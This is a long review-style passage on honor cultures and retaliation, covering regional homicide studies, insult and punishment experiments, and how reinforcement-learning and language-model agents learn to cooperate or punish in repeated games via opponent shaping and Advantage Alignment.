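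That result has two possible explanations. Herding regions may be poorer, and poverty alone may make men violent. Alternatively, dry and hilly land may have produced both poverty and a code of honor, in which case controlling for poverty removes part of the effect the researchers were looking for. Statistics on present-day counties can't easily distinguish between these explanations, and Uskul and Cross mention the suggestion that researchers instead measure directly how much people herded in the past.

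Grosjean found that the number of sheep and hogs per person in 1840 did not predict homicide, either alone or, across all the counties, in combination with Scots-Irish settlement. In the South, though, Scots-Irish settlement predicted more homicide where there had been more livestock. Similarly, Baller and colleagues (2009) found that the number of Presbyterian churches in 1850, which they used as a sign of Scots-Irish settlement, predicted killings that arose from arguments between 1983 and 1998 in areas where herding had dominated agriculture. Herding may have helped to keep a code of honor going among people who already had one, but these results don't suggest that it was enough to create one.

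Nisbett thought only part of the South's honor came from herders. The University of Michigan news article about his work, *English cavaliers responsible for Southern predisposition to violence*, also blames the region's English cavaliers and describes the Scottish and Irish immigrants as "equally quick to bristle at insults".

The psychologist P. J. Henry (2009) proposed a different link between poverty and insults. He argued that people with low status guard their social worth more closely, so an insult that a rich man could laugh off is a serious threat to a poor one. This would explain violence in herding societies, where many people have low status, and also in unequal societies that never kept animals. Daly and Wilson (2010) doubted that old norms were needed to explain the South's high homicide rate. If inequality and poor prospects make it worthwhile for young men today to take risks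 in competing with one another, those incentives could keep homicide high even without norms inherited from eighteenth-century settlers.

These accounts make different predictions about people who move. If present incentives cause the violence, a man who leaves a violent place for a well-paid job elsewhere should soon behave like his new neighbors, but if the violence comes from a code of honor he learned as a boy, he should keep some of that code after he moves.

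Slavery is another possible explanation, since slaveholders used violence routinely and their courts accepted it. Cohen attributes a separate kind of violence to slavery, which people use to discipline those under their authority. Corporal punishment, for instance, was most common in the more settled of the former slave states. The West scores high on honor-related violence without a history of slavery, so slavery can't easily account for the whole pattern. Grosjean also controlled for the number of slaves in each county in 1790, and the link between Scots-Irish settlement and later homicide remained.

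### Scots-Irish settlement and later homicide

More than 200,000 Scots-Irish, mostly Presbyterians from the north of Ireland, sailed to America between 1717 and 1775. They came from places where courts were weak and families settled disputes by feud or payment. According to Grosjean's summary of colonial homicide records compiled by the historian Randolph Roth, the Scots-Irish made up less than 4 percent of the population of New England and Virginia between 1676 and 1800 but 18 percent of those who committed homicide. Their homicide rate was therefore at least five times that of other colonists. Around 1800 they were as violent in New England as in Virginia.

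Grosjean asked whether the places where the Scots-Irish settled are still more violent. The 1790 census recorded settlers' origins in 147 counties, all in the East. Grosjean compared the share of each county's settlers who were Scots-Irish or Scottish with the county's homicide rate from 2000 to 2007. She found no sign in the North that counties with a larger share had more homicide. In the Deep South, which here means Virginia and the Carolinas, each additional percentage point was associated with a 25 percent higher rate of homicide by white offenders, or 18 percent when comparing only counties in the same state.

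Homicide by white offenders was rare in these counties, at about 1.9 per 100,000 white people a year, so a 25 percent increase means about one more killing a year for every 200,000 white people. That is still a surprisingly large effect for 1 percent of the population. If the descendants of that 1 percent were still 1 percent of the population and had committed all the additional killings, they would have had to kill at about 25 times the average rate. Either their neighbors took up the same norms, as some historians believe, or the Scots-Irish share is partly a proxy for something else about the places where they settled.

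Grosjean tried to rule out the second possibility in several ways. Germans had arrived at about the same time and for similar reasons, but the counties where they settled do not have more homicide. Counties with more Scots-Irish settlers tended to be richer and more literate in later years, so poverty is an unlikely explanation. Robbery and drunkenness were not consistently higher in those counties, and the additional killings were mostly between acquaintances, with a handgun or a blunt object. Grosjean also used distance to Shallow Ford, a river crossing on the wagon road south, to predict where the Scots-Irish would settle for reasons unconnected with local crime, and the link with homicide held.

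The study is carefully designed but has little data. Only 39 of the counties are in the Deep South, and the analysis adjusts for more than a dozen other characteristics. The finding about acquaintances is no longer statistically significant when Grosjean compares counties within the same state.

The link between Scots-Irish settlement and homicide depended on the quality of government. Grosjean measured this by how long each county had existed in 1790, since sheriffs and courts came with incorporation, and by how many newspapers it had per person in 1840. In an average county, one more percentage point of Scots-Irish settlers was associated with 15 percent more homicide by white offenders. In a hypothetical county with the shortest history and the fewest newspapers per person, the figure was 80 percent. For the oldest county with the most newspapers, the estimated effect was negative. Weak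 institutions did not predict more homicide on their own. Grosjean concludes that settlers passed the code to their children only where it was useful, but warns that whatever made institutions weak could also have affected crime.

The effect is also fading. Between 1980 and 2007 it shrank by about 3.4 percent a year in the South, fast enough to halve every twenty years. Deep Southerners of Scots-Irish ancestry are more likely than others to own a gun and to distrust the Supreme Court, and this too holds mainly for those born before 1953.

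### Places where the law arrived late

Police and courts reduce how much victims need to retaliate to deter offenders. Suppose an offender gains 2 points from an offence and loses 12 if caught. If police catch one offender in ten, the expected penalty is 1.2 points, and a victim has to add only slightly more than 0.8 to deter the offence. If they catch one in four, the expected penalty is 3, and the victim doesn't need to add anything. Much of the revenge that people still take long after effective courts arrive is therefore probably disproportionate in the strict sense.

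The North-West Mounted Police, or Mounties, built forts on the prairies of western Canada before most settlers came. *The Mounties, Hockey Violence, and the Origins of Peace in the Canadian Prairies* (2015), by the economist Pascual Restrepo, compares settlements near the forts, which had police from the beginning, with settlements farther away, which did not. Restrepo describes the results in *Canada's History of Violence* (The New York Times, 2015).

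No homicide statistics survive from the period, but the 1911 census shows that remote settlements had more widows than widowers, which suggests that many men were dying young. Restrepo suspects homicide, though farm accidents or dangerous work could also explain this. Records from 2014 are clearer. Communities that had been at least 62 miles from a fort during settlement had 45 percent more homicides per person and 55 percent more violent crime than those closer in. The difference remained after Restrepo accounted for population and urbanization, even though the police had long since reached the whole region.

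Restrepo then looked at 737 professional hockey players born on the prairies. Those from beyond the reach of the forts averaged about 1.4 penalty minutes a game between 1980 and 2007, compared with about 1 minute for the others. That is one extra two-minute penalty every five games. The gap remained when he compared players of similar size and experience who played the same position on the same team.

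Hockey players who have left home for the same league face the same referees and earn their living in the same way, so their present incentives are much more alike than those of people in two different towns. The gap in penalties between players from different regions is therefore some of the best evidence that incentives alone don't explain regional violence. But referees penalize many things besides retaliation, including tripping an opponent who has done nothing wrong, and a coach may want an aggressive player because he intimidates the other team. Many players also relied less on the habits they had brought from home as they gained experience in the league.

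The Mounties did not choose their fort sites at random. Places far from a fort may also have been far from railways, doctors and good land, and some of those disadvantages may have lasted. The Mounties also imposed colonial rule on Indigenous peoples, so they were not a neutral authority for everyone. Restrepo finds that early policing displaced violent customs that immigrants had brought with them. This suggests that newcomers adapted to the police they found, which makes remoteness a less complete explanation.

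Mineral discoveries in the United States provide a second test. Prospectors sometimes found gold or silver before an area had a county government within a state, when a miner had to defend his claim himself, and sometimes afterward, when he could go to court. *The Wild West is Wild* (Couttenier, Grosjean and Sangnier, 2017) argues that this order was largely accidental, since the government expanded mainly because of population and geopolitics, and prospectors searched wherever they could.

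They first used historical homicide records from 63 counties between 1790 and 1900.

| Counties, 1790–1900 | Homicides per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| No mineral discoveries | 7 |
| Discoveries only after state government arrived | 10 |
| Some discoveries before state government arrived | 24 |

In counties of the last kind, homicide roughly doubled in years when prospectors made a further discovery, but discoveries had no such effect in other counties. The evidence is thin, because only five counties had early discoveries, three of them in California, and the main result falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers also had to estimate population between censuses. A gold strike can bring thousands of men to a county within months, and if the estimate misses them, the homicide rate will look higher than it was.

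Couttenier and colleagues also could not observe violence during the lawless years, because nobody took a census before a county had a government. They saw only that later mineral discoveries brought more killing to counties with a lawless past. The early miners may have left violent norms behind, or these counties may have had larger and wilder mining booms throughout.

The second analysis covers all 3,108 counties in the contiguous United States, of which 217 had mineral discoveries before state government was established. In 2000 these counties still had more murders and assaults, while later discoveries made no consistent difference. The result held when only counties with minerals were compared. Early discoveries had hardly any effect on property or drug crime, so these counties were not more lawless in general. But the effect on violent crime is small. When early discoveries rose by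 one standard deviation, violent crime rose by about 4 percent of a standard deviation. Education and income had effects of about 5 percent each in the same analysis.

The economists Anderson and Hill argued that the West was "not so wild", because miners and ranchers enforced property rights privately without much bloodshed. The homicide rates make that hard to accept as a general description. But some groups without a state do keep order, as the Turkana did when their elders banished thieves. These data also don't separate mining camps that had their own courts from those that didn't.

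Neither natural experiment quite establishes that the surviving violence is excessive. Couttenier and colleagues explain that local norms can affect how the law works. If jurors sympathize with a man who shot someone over an insult, they may acquit him or accept a lighter charge, and then the law deters violence less there than in the next county, even though the statutes are the same. People in such a place would still have some reason to defend themselves, and so to keep the code that weakens the courts. Restrepo also found that people from areas beyond the Mounties' reach are more likely to vote for the party that opposes gun restrictions.

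Over a much longer period, homicide fell as states grew stronger. The criminologist Manuel Eisner compiled estimates for western Europe of roughly 20 to 40 homicides per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages and about 1 by the mid-twentieth century. The sociologist Norbert Elias had already argued that as rulers monopolized force, people learned to control their own violent impulses. But over the same centuries literacy spread, trade grew, men stopped carrying swords, and surgeons became better at saving the wounded. Because these changes overlapped, the decline is consistent with the idea that courts make revenge unnecessary, but it can't show how much of the decline courts caused.

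### Whether a violent reputation protects its holder

The case for honor as deterrence assumes that people with a reputation for violence are attacked less often. Homicide rates can't test this directly, because they mostly measure what such people do to others, but some records contain hints that it is wrong. Grosjean quotes Roth's finding that in colonial New England the Scots-Irish were more than twice as likely as other colonists both to commit murder and to be murdered. About two-thirds of the victims of Scots-Irish killers were themselves Scottish or Irish, so the group's reputation did not keep its members safe from one another.

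A violent reputation does not seem to have kept robbers away either. If readiness to fight deterred them, robbery should be less common in Southern counties with more Scots-Irish settlers, but Grosjean found no consistent difference. This evidence is weak because it rests on arrests of white men in a few counties, and robbers today may know nothing about who settled a county. The reputation might still have protected livestock in 1750.

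Schools allow closer study because pupils know one another and are often unsupervised. *Honor in the Wild* (Windzio and Baier, 2023) uses surveys of 26,284 pupils, aged about 15 on average, in 1,365 classes in the German state of Lower Saxony. Pupils rated how much they agreed with statements such as that a man is a weakling if he won't use violence against insults. About 16 percent reported that they had deliberately hit or kicked another student, or extorted money or belongings, in the previous semester.

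Windzio and Baier started from the prober-retaliator, a variant of Maynard Smith and Price's retaliator that occasionally attacks to see whether its opponent will hit back, and keeps attacking if it doesn't. Probing should be a bad idea in a class full of pupils who would hit back, so the researchers expected a pupil's own belief in honor to have less effect on violence in classes where many others shared it.

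| Average belief in honor in the class | Increase in the chance of violence when a pupil's own belief goes from low to high |
|---|---|
| Low | 7.9 percentage points |
| High | 5.8 percentage points |

The researchers predicted this pattern, which suggests that some pupils refrain from attacking classmates who might retaliate. But the effect is not very robust, since it was no longer statistically significant among boys alone when all the controls were included. The researchers also expected more violence in classes where belief in honor was unequal, because bullies there would find easier targets, but found no such effect.

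Despite this deterrence, pupils in classes with stronger honor norms were more violent overall. Windzio and Baier calculated that if a pupil's own belief in honor and the class average both rose from the overall average to the level of the most honor-minded class in the sample, the chance of violence would rise from 16 to 27 percent. For deterrence to bring it back to 16 percent, belief in honor would have to be more than two and a half times as far above average as in that class. In the earlier model of owners and thieves, fights became less common once enough owners were willing to resist. If German classrooms have a similar turning point, no class in the sample was far enough past it to be as peaceful as an average class.

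The survey measured whether pupils hit others, so it can't show whether those who believed in honor were hit less often. A boy with a fearsome reputation might be safe while making the class more dangerous for everyone else.

The sociologist Elijah Anderson used the phrase "code of the street" for the honor code of poor neighborhoods in Philadelphia, where residents don't expect the police to protect them. Stewart, Schreck and Simons (2006) followed African American adolescents to test whether the code protected them. Those who adopted it became victims of violence more often, even after the researchers controlled for neighborhood danger.

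Adolescents may adopt the code because someone is already threatening them, in which case they might have suffered even more without it. A survey can control for neighborhood but not for every personal threat. Still, Anderson's fieldwork suggests why the code could backfire. Young people gain status by challenging others successfully, and they presumably gain more by beating someone known for toughness. A reputation that deters thieves, who want only money, may therefore attract rivals seeking status.

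Suppose looking tough spares a young man five thefts a year, each a loss of 1 point, but leads to one extra fight in which he has an even chance of losing 12 points. On average he saves 5 points and loses 6, so he would be slightly better off looking less tough. If he could deter the same thieves by reporting them to someone who would act on it, he would save the 5 points and avoid the fight.

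## Experiments on insult, punishment and escalation in people

Surveys cannot easily show whether the code of the street endangers the adolescents who adopt it, or whether they adopt it because they are already in danger. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing people at random to receive the same provocation. Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues did this in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (1996) with white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in the North or the South.

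### A bump in the corridor

Each student had to walk down a long, narrow corridor to hand in a questionnaire. As he passed, an actor working at a filing cabinet slammed the drawer, bumped him with a shoulder, called him an "asshole" and left through a door. Students in a comparison group made the same walk without being insulted. The researchers ran three experiments, with 83, 173 and 148 men, and measured different reactions in each.

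In the first experiment, the students finished a story in which a man at a party tries to kiss another man's fiancée. In the second, the researchers took saliva samples from the students before and after the walk and tested them for cortisol, a hormone that rises with stress, and testosterone, which rises in contests for dominance. In the third, a man 6 feet 3 inches tall and weighing 250 pounds walked down the middle of the corridor straight at the student. Tables along the walls left room for only one person to pass, so one of them had to give way, as in the game of Chicken. The large man estimated how close the student came before giving way.

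| Measure | Southerners, insulted | Southerners, not insulted | Northerners, insulted | Northerners, not insulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the story a violent ending | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| Average rise in cortisol | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Average rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Distance at which they gave way | 37 inches | 108 inches | 59 inches | 75 inches |

Southerners who were not insulted were if anything more polite than northerners, stepping aside about nine feet from the large man, compared with about six feet for northerners. Those who were insulted kept walking until he was about three feet away, while an insult changed northerners' behavior much less. Insulted southerners also seemed more domineering to a second, smaller man who shook their hands.

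The insult made no difference on many other measures. Insulted southerners did not volunteer for stronger electric shocks, turn word fragments into more hostile words, boast more about drinking and fast driving, or expect ambiguous incidents to end in a fight. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an insult affects southerners only in situations that involve honor and have real consequences for their status. That may be right, but they made this distinction after seeing the results, and with so many measures, a few are likely to differ by chance.

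None of these reactions was strictly retaliation, because the man who gave the insult had left and the man in the corridor had done nothing wrong. The experiments suggest that an insult made southerners more ready for a contest with a stranger, but they didn't measure how harshly the students would retaliate against the person who insulted them.

Cohen and colleagues offer two explanations for the regional difference. Southerners may find a rude stranger more shocking because they are used to better manners, or they may have learned different rules about what a man should do when someone insults him. The researchers believe both explanations but could not separate them. If the first explanation is right, a southerner's stronger reaction could still be in proportion to the offence as he experienced it.

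Reputation models predict that people will react more strongly in front of an audience. Some students were insulted in front of witnesses and others were not, but this made no clear difference to how they behaved. Southerners did believe that a witness thought them less manly. The researchers think the test was weak because the witnesses were strangers the students would never see again. But we would also expect this result if the men reacted out of anger or habit, without considering who was watching.

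### Small samples and few replications

The third experiment included 60 southerners, about 20 each in the public-insult, private-insult and no-insult groups. The uninsulted southerners' distances in the corridor varied so much that their average could easily be off by 40 inches in either direction. To find enough southerners, the researchers also widened their definition of the South, which by the third experiment included Colorado, Kansas and Nevada.

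They argue that this, along with the students' wealth and their decision to leave the South for college, should have reduced any regional difference. This is plausible, but southerners were also a minority at Michigan, which might have made them more sensitive to an insult. The researchers wanted someone to repeat the work at a southern university.

The hormone results are weaker evidence of a regional difference than the main statistical test suggests. That test compared insulted southerners with the other three groups combined, so it can give a positive result even when the insult affected northerners almost as much. A stricter test compares the insult's effect on southerners with its effect on northerners. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, assuming groups of equal size, suggests that the corridor result passes this stricter test but neither hormone result does.

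Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook audiT* (2019), a critique of how one textbook presents these experiments, also identifies the corridor encounter as the only clear statistical result. Its author knew of no attempt to replicate the experiments.

Jones (2010), in *Culture of honor, psychopathy, and aggression*, gave an insult test to 81 students at Emory University, in the South. The dissertation was mainly about psychopathy, so it was not a close replication. Jones measured honor culture by region, home city size and questionnaire, and concluded that the link between honor culture and aggression may have limits.

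In *A Bumpy Train Ride*, IJzerman, van Dijk and Gallucci (2007) had an actor bump into 21 of 42 male passengers on a local train in the Netherlands and say "Hey, watch it!" All the men then answered nine questions about how much honor mattered to them. Among the bumped men, those who cared a great deal about honor looked much angrier to observers than those who cared little, at about 6.0 and 3.5 on a seven-point scale. This links the reaction to a person's own norms, which the Michigan experiments did not measure. But 21 men is a tiny sample, and people who look angry do not necessarily retaliate.

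The review *The role of honour in interpersonal, intrapersonal and intergroup processes* cites later studies that link threats to honor with aggression among Turkish and Dutch-Turkish participants. That link therefore has support from several populations, but the figures from the Michigan corridor still rest on one set of experiments.

### Employers and newspapers

A man deciding whether to answer an insult with force may also consider how others will treat him afterward. *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor* reports two experiments. In the first, southern and western employers replied more warmly to job applications from a man who had killed someone in a fight. In the second, Nisbett and Cohen sent newspapers the facts of a stabbing that followed an insult to the attacker's family and asked for a story. Southern and western papers wrote stories that were more sympathetic to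 the attacker and presented the stabbing as more justified.

Both experiments included control cases in which the crime had nothing to do with honor. Southern and western institutions were more sympathetic toward violence in defense of honor but not toward crime or violence in general, much as the attitude surveys had found.

The employer study provides limited evidence. Replication Index points out that some of the regional differences in employers' replies were not statistically significant. A friendly letter also doesn't show that an employer would have hired the applicant. Still, the experiments suggest how an honor norm could last in places with working courts. If violence over an insult does less damage to a man's job prospects and his reputation in the local paper, he loses less by retaliating harshly, even if doing so is no more useful than before.

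### What punishing earns in repeated games

*Winners Don't Punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people gain by retaliating harshly. In the study, 104 students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. Some could only cooperate or defect, while others could also punish, which took 4 points from their partner and 1 from themselves. The option to punish raised the level of cooperation but not average earnings. Players who punished most tended to earn least, and the top earners never punished but answered defection with defection.

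In this game, the third move, costly punishment, was a poor choice and disproportionate in the strict sense. In one version, a cooperator gave up 1 point and the partner gained 3, while a defector took 1 point from the partner. A player therefore gained 2 points by defecting instead of cooperating. If the partner defected in the next round, the offender lost 1 point instead of gaining 3, a difference of 4. Each match had a three-in-four chance of continuing, so the expected loss was 3 points, more than the 2 gained. Punishing instead of defecting raised the expected loss to 5.25 points but left the partner 2 points worse off.

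Punishment may not account for the whole difference in earnings, because a player who happens to meet many defectors will earn little and also have more reasons to punish. *When Punishment Pays* objects that the simulations of costly punishment cover only pairs, and the same objection can be made against this experiment.

People differ in how much harm they can do, and a strong player might be able to punish a weak one safely. To test this, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, paired strong and weak players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with punishment. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner had cooperated. Punishing them as well did not make them any more likely to cooperate, and in some circumstances it made them more likely to defect again and to retaliate.

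### Leniency when accidents happen

Those games left out accidents, which in theory should make harsh players earn less. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) added them. In the main versions of the game, a computer reversed one move in eight. Players knew this rate and learned when their own move had been reversed, but not when their partner's had, so they could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. Each of the 384 participants played a series of matches, always with a new partner. After every round, a match had a seven-in-eight chance of continuing.

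In about two-thirds of eight-round matches, a partner who always means to cooperate will defect by accident at least once. Players seem to have allowed for this. The table takes the versions of the game with errors in which cooperation could be an equilibrium and compares them with similar games without errors, some from earlier experiments.

| How often players cooperated | Games without errors | Games with errors |
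|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the partner's first defection | 13–42% | 63–77% |
| Immediately after cooperation had broken down | 6–28% | 18–33% |

Accidents made people much slower to retaliate. They had a smaller effect on forgiveness, where the ranges overlap. Many players used a strategy such as tit-for-two-tats, which defects once after the partner defects twice in a row. Others used a patient version of grim trigger, which rarely starts a feud over an accident because it waits for two or three defections, but then never cooperates again.

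Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the successful strategies were lenient and many were also forgiving, while players who always defected did badly. Fudenberg and colleagues also had participants divide money between themselves and a stranger, to see whether the lenient players were kinder. They concluded that leniency and forgiveness came mainly from strategic thinking.

This result has better support than the insult experiments. FORRT's catalog of replications, in its entry for *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, records one attempt to repeat the study, by Camerer and colleagues (2016), and lists it as successful. The study suggests that people can learn restraint within about ninety minutes if they are told that accidents are common and if they lose money by overreacting, though people outside the laboratory seldom know how often accidents happen.

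### Punishing the punishers

Economists study punishment in larger groups with the public goods game, in which each member decides how many points to put into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally among the members, so the group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each member earns the most by contributing nothing. In many experiments, members contribute much more when they can give up points to reduce the earnings of those who contribute little.

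Those experiments usually stop the exchange after one punishment. *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) let members who had been punished retaliate against whoever had punished them, and they did so after about a quarter of all punishments. Fear of retaliation made cooperators less willing to punish, which removed much of the deterrent, and contributions collapsed. The punishment that remained still did some harm, and groups earned less than groups with no punishment at all.

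*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) tested the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities around the world. Group members could give up 1 point to take 3 from another member. In cities such as Boston and Melbourne, students mostly punished people who had contributed less than they had. In others, including Muscat and Athens, they also often punished people who had contributed as much or more, even though these people had committed no offence to deter.

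One explanation for punishing generous contributors is revenge. Players did not know who had punished them, but generous contributors were the most likely suspects. Punishment of contributors was more common in societies with weak norms of civic cooperation and weak rule of law. This fits the idea that people without reliable courts become more willing to retaliate. But data from sixteen groups of students can't show whether the weak institutions or the willingness to retaliate came first, and the countries differ in many other ways.

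*Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* compared people inclined to cooperate when others do with people inclined to contribute nothing, and found that both types punished low contributors to about the same degree. How readily someone punishes therefore does little to predict how well they will treat a cooperative partner.

### Escalation without a wish for revenge

Retaliation can become excessive even when each side wants only to get even. Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003), in *Two Eyes for an Eye*, had pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's fingers through a device that measured the force. Each person had instructions to press exactly as hard as the other had just pressed, and neither knew the other's instructions. On average, the force increased by 38 percent at every turn.

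At that rate, a press grows to about thirteen times its original strength in eight turns, even though both people are trying to match each other. The researchers attributed this to the brain predicting and weakening the sensations that a person's own actions produce, which makes a push feel lighter to the person who gives it than to the person who receives it. In a related test, people used too much force when they pressed directly on their own finger to match a machine's push, but they were much more accurate when they controlled the force with a joystick.

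Only a few pairs took part, and the mechanism concerns touch, so it doesn't explain why someone would overreact to an insult or a broken contract. But if people also underestimate other kinds of harm they do, a rule of returning equal harm won't stop a feud. To stop it, each side would have to do much less harm than it believes it has suffered.

Misreading an accident as an attack has a similar effect. In the main versions of Fudenberg and colleagues' game, anyone who took every defection as deliberate would have punished a well-meaning partner about once in eight rounds. *Making the world a more hostile place* asked 1,831 people how they would interpret and respond to imagined incidents that were harmless, ambiguous or hostile. People who believed more strongly in honor tended to see more hostility in others' behavior, which was in turn linked to more aggression.

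These are answers about imagined incidents, and they don't establish that honor norms cause the suspicion. The insult in the Michigan experiments did not make southerners expect more trouble from ambiguous incidents. The two results are compatible if honor norms shape how a person usually sees others and a single insult does little to change that view.

A person who mistakes an accident for an attack may respond with exactly the force that a real attack would justify. Their error is in judging what happened, and making them less vengeful would not correct it.

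### Revenge that deters nobody

Errors of perception can't explain all retaliation. Jackson, Choi and Gelfand's review describes players who take revenge on partners they won't meet again. These players may be acting from habit, or they may hope to teach the offender a lesson that will benefit someone else.

Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, tested whether people punish even when doing so can't change the offender's behavior. Participants could give up money to reduce the earnings of someone who had behaved unfairly, and the offender would never find out about the punishment. Both victims and uninvolved observers often punished anyway. They may have been acting out of habit, but if so, the habit extended to punishment that couldn't teach the offender anything.

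Other results that look like revenge are harder to interpret. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, people who played against extortionate strategies refused to cooperate fully, which reduced their own earnings and the extortioner's even more. They may have wanted to hurt an unfair partner, or they may have been holding out for better terms.

People seem to base the size of a punishment on how serious the offence is, rather than on deterrence. In *Why Do We Punish?* (Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson, 2002), people judged offences that differed in seriousness and in how likely the authorities were to detect them. Their judgments followed seriousness and hardly responded to the chance of detection, even though many said they supported deterrence.

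A person who punishes this way will often punish too little when offenders are rarely caught. They will punish too much when offenders are certain to be caught and gained much less than the victim lost.

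## What punishments reinforcement learning agents learn

People tend to match a punishment to the seriousness of the offence, whereas a trained agent's punishments depend on what its training rewarded. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning usually don't learn to punish, because they end up defecting whatever their partners do.

### Why ordinary training ends in defection

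An ordinary learning algorithm treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment. It soon learns that defecting earns 1 or 2 points more than cooperating in any single round. Cooperating earns more over time only if the partner reciprocates, and early in training the partner has not learned to. Both agents therefore defect more and more. Once both defect most of the time, an agent that tries cooperating gets 0 points instead of 1 and learns not to try again.

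Language models start with more cooperative habits, but Piche and colleagues found that they lose these habits when each agent is rewarded for its own points. The researchers trained open models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, to play three games against themselves. All of the models drifted toward the payoffs that two agents would get if both always defected. In a game about dividing items, they learned to ask for every item. In a game with messages, they truthfully shared their private information and then claimed all the coins anyway.

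Rewarding each agent for the sum of both players' points restores cooperation but leaves the agents open to exploitation. In the game with messages, two agents trained this way earned 49.9 points a round each, almost the maximum of 50. When one of them played an agent trained on its own points, it earned 17.5 and its opponent earned 50.6. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reports the same weakness in a similar game, where agents trained on summed rewards never learned to stop cooperating with a partner that defected.

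### Shaping what the partner learns

Opponent shaping addresses this by training an agent to account for how its behavior changes what its partner learns. Foerster and colleagues introduced the first such algorithm, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), in 2018. LOLA assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner and computes the partner's next small change in strategy. It then adjusts the agent to score well against the changed partner. If defecting loses the partner points, the partner will next shift toward cooperation, so the agent gains by making defection unprofitable.

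LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes such results as agents spontaneously rediscovering strategies that game theorists already knew.

While its partner is still learning, an agent might do better by retaliating harder than deterrence will eventually require, because a larger loss should push the partner's learning further. An agent can also shape its partner's learning in order to exploit the partner. Piche and colleagues mention work by Segura and colleagues (2025) in which language-model agents steered their partners into exploitable play.

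LOLA is impractical for language models because its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. Duque and colleagues developed Advantage Alignment, which needs less computation. They assume that the partner tries to maximize its own reward and is more likely to choose actions with higher expected reward. The reward the partner can expect from an action depends partly on what the agent does next, so the agent can encourage actions that helped it by treating the partner well afterward, and discourage harmful ones by treating the partner badly. Duque and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, LOLA does much the same thing less directly.

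### The update and what it rewards

An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the agent's average result from the same situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage. Advantage Alignment uses this quantity instead:

A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × [γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + …]

A₁(t) is the agent's own advantage in the current round, as in ordinary training, and A₂(t) is the partner's advantage in the same round. The bracket adds up the agent's own past advantages, so it is negative if the agent has recently done badly. The discount factor γ, which Piche and colleagues set at 0.9 or 0.96, gives recent rounds more weight. β sets the weight of the added term, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training.

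| How the game has gone for the agent | Effect on actions that help the partner | Effect on actions that hurt the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Well | More likely | Less likely |
| Badly | Less likely | More likely |

The added term grows with the agent's past losses and with the harm the agent now does to its partner. It does not include the partner's gain from the offence, although the smallest punishment that would deter the partner depends on that gain. In this respect, the update resembles how people punish in experiments.

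The bracket also affects how long retaliation lasts. Suppose a partner defects once in the prisoner's dilemma and then cooperates. The agent first loses 3 points compared with mutual cooperation, then gains 2 in each round it retaliates. If we treat these differences as the advantages and set γ at 0.9, the bracket stays negative for two rounds of retaliation and then turns positive, which favors cooperation again. The bracket would stay negative for longer in a game where the offence does more harm and retaliation earns the agent less. This is only a rough guide, because real advantages include later rewards and training compares them with an average over many games.

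More worryingly, Piche and colleagues found that when they set β too high, agents could increase the added term by doing badly themselves. The term multiplies two advantages, so it is positive when both are negative. To avoid this, the researchers chose the smallest β that reliably kept each game away from constant defection. A developer who raised β to make agents more reciprocal could end up rewarding mutual harm.

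The update may also leave an excessive punishment in place once agents have settled on it. Duque and colleagues proved that the update's added term is zero when the agents play a Nash equilibrium. Two agents playing grim trigger can be in such an equilibrium, and the term would then not make them more forgiving. This is another case of the problem with punishments that training never triggers.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the formula to more than two agents. It multiplies the effect on each of the other agents by the same factor, the agent's own past advantages, and adds up the results. Taken literally, if one partner has just harmed the agent, the update favors actions that hurt every partner, including those who did nothing. Averaging over many games may remove some of this effect. If it doesn't, the agents would have the problem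 Reiter and colleagues described, in which a player retaliates against one partner for another's defection.

### Three games for language models

Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on three games of ten rounds each. They trained it eight times on each game, with different random seeds. The first game was the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs.

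In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each player values each type of item at either 1 or 10 points per item, and both players can see all the values. At least one type is worth more to one player than to the other. The players simultaneously ask for between zero and ten of each type. If their requests for a type total more than ten, the game divides those items in proportion to the requests. The players' combined score is highest when each item goes to whoever values it more.

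Trust-and-Split has only coins, but the players don't know what the coins are worth to them. Each player receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages before making their requests, so they can reveal their hands or lie about them. They see both hands at the end of the round.

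In half of the training games, the agent played against an earlier copy of itself instead of the current one. Without earlier copies, agents in Split No-Comm earned only as much as agents that always defect, though performance fell little in the other two games. Agents trained with earlier copies but without the added term still learned to defect. Training also reduced the role of luck by comparing only games that began with the same random conditions. This helped most in Trust-and-Split, where agents hardly improved without it.

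In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with one another and with constant cooperators, and lost only the first round to constant defectors. The table shows average points per round in the other two games. The cooperators and defectors in Trust-and-Split were also trained agents, because a fixed rule cannot hold a conversation.

| Game and partner | Agent's score | Partner's score |
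|---|---|---|
| Split No-Comm, a copy of itself | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| Split No-Comm, a cooperator | 134.0 | 102.7 |
| Split No-Comm, a defector | 82.0 | 86.5 |
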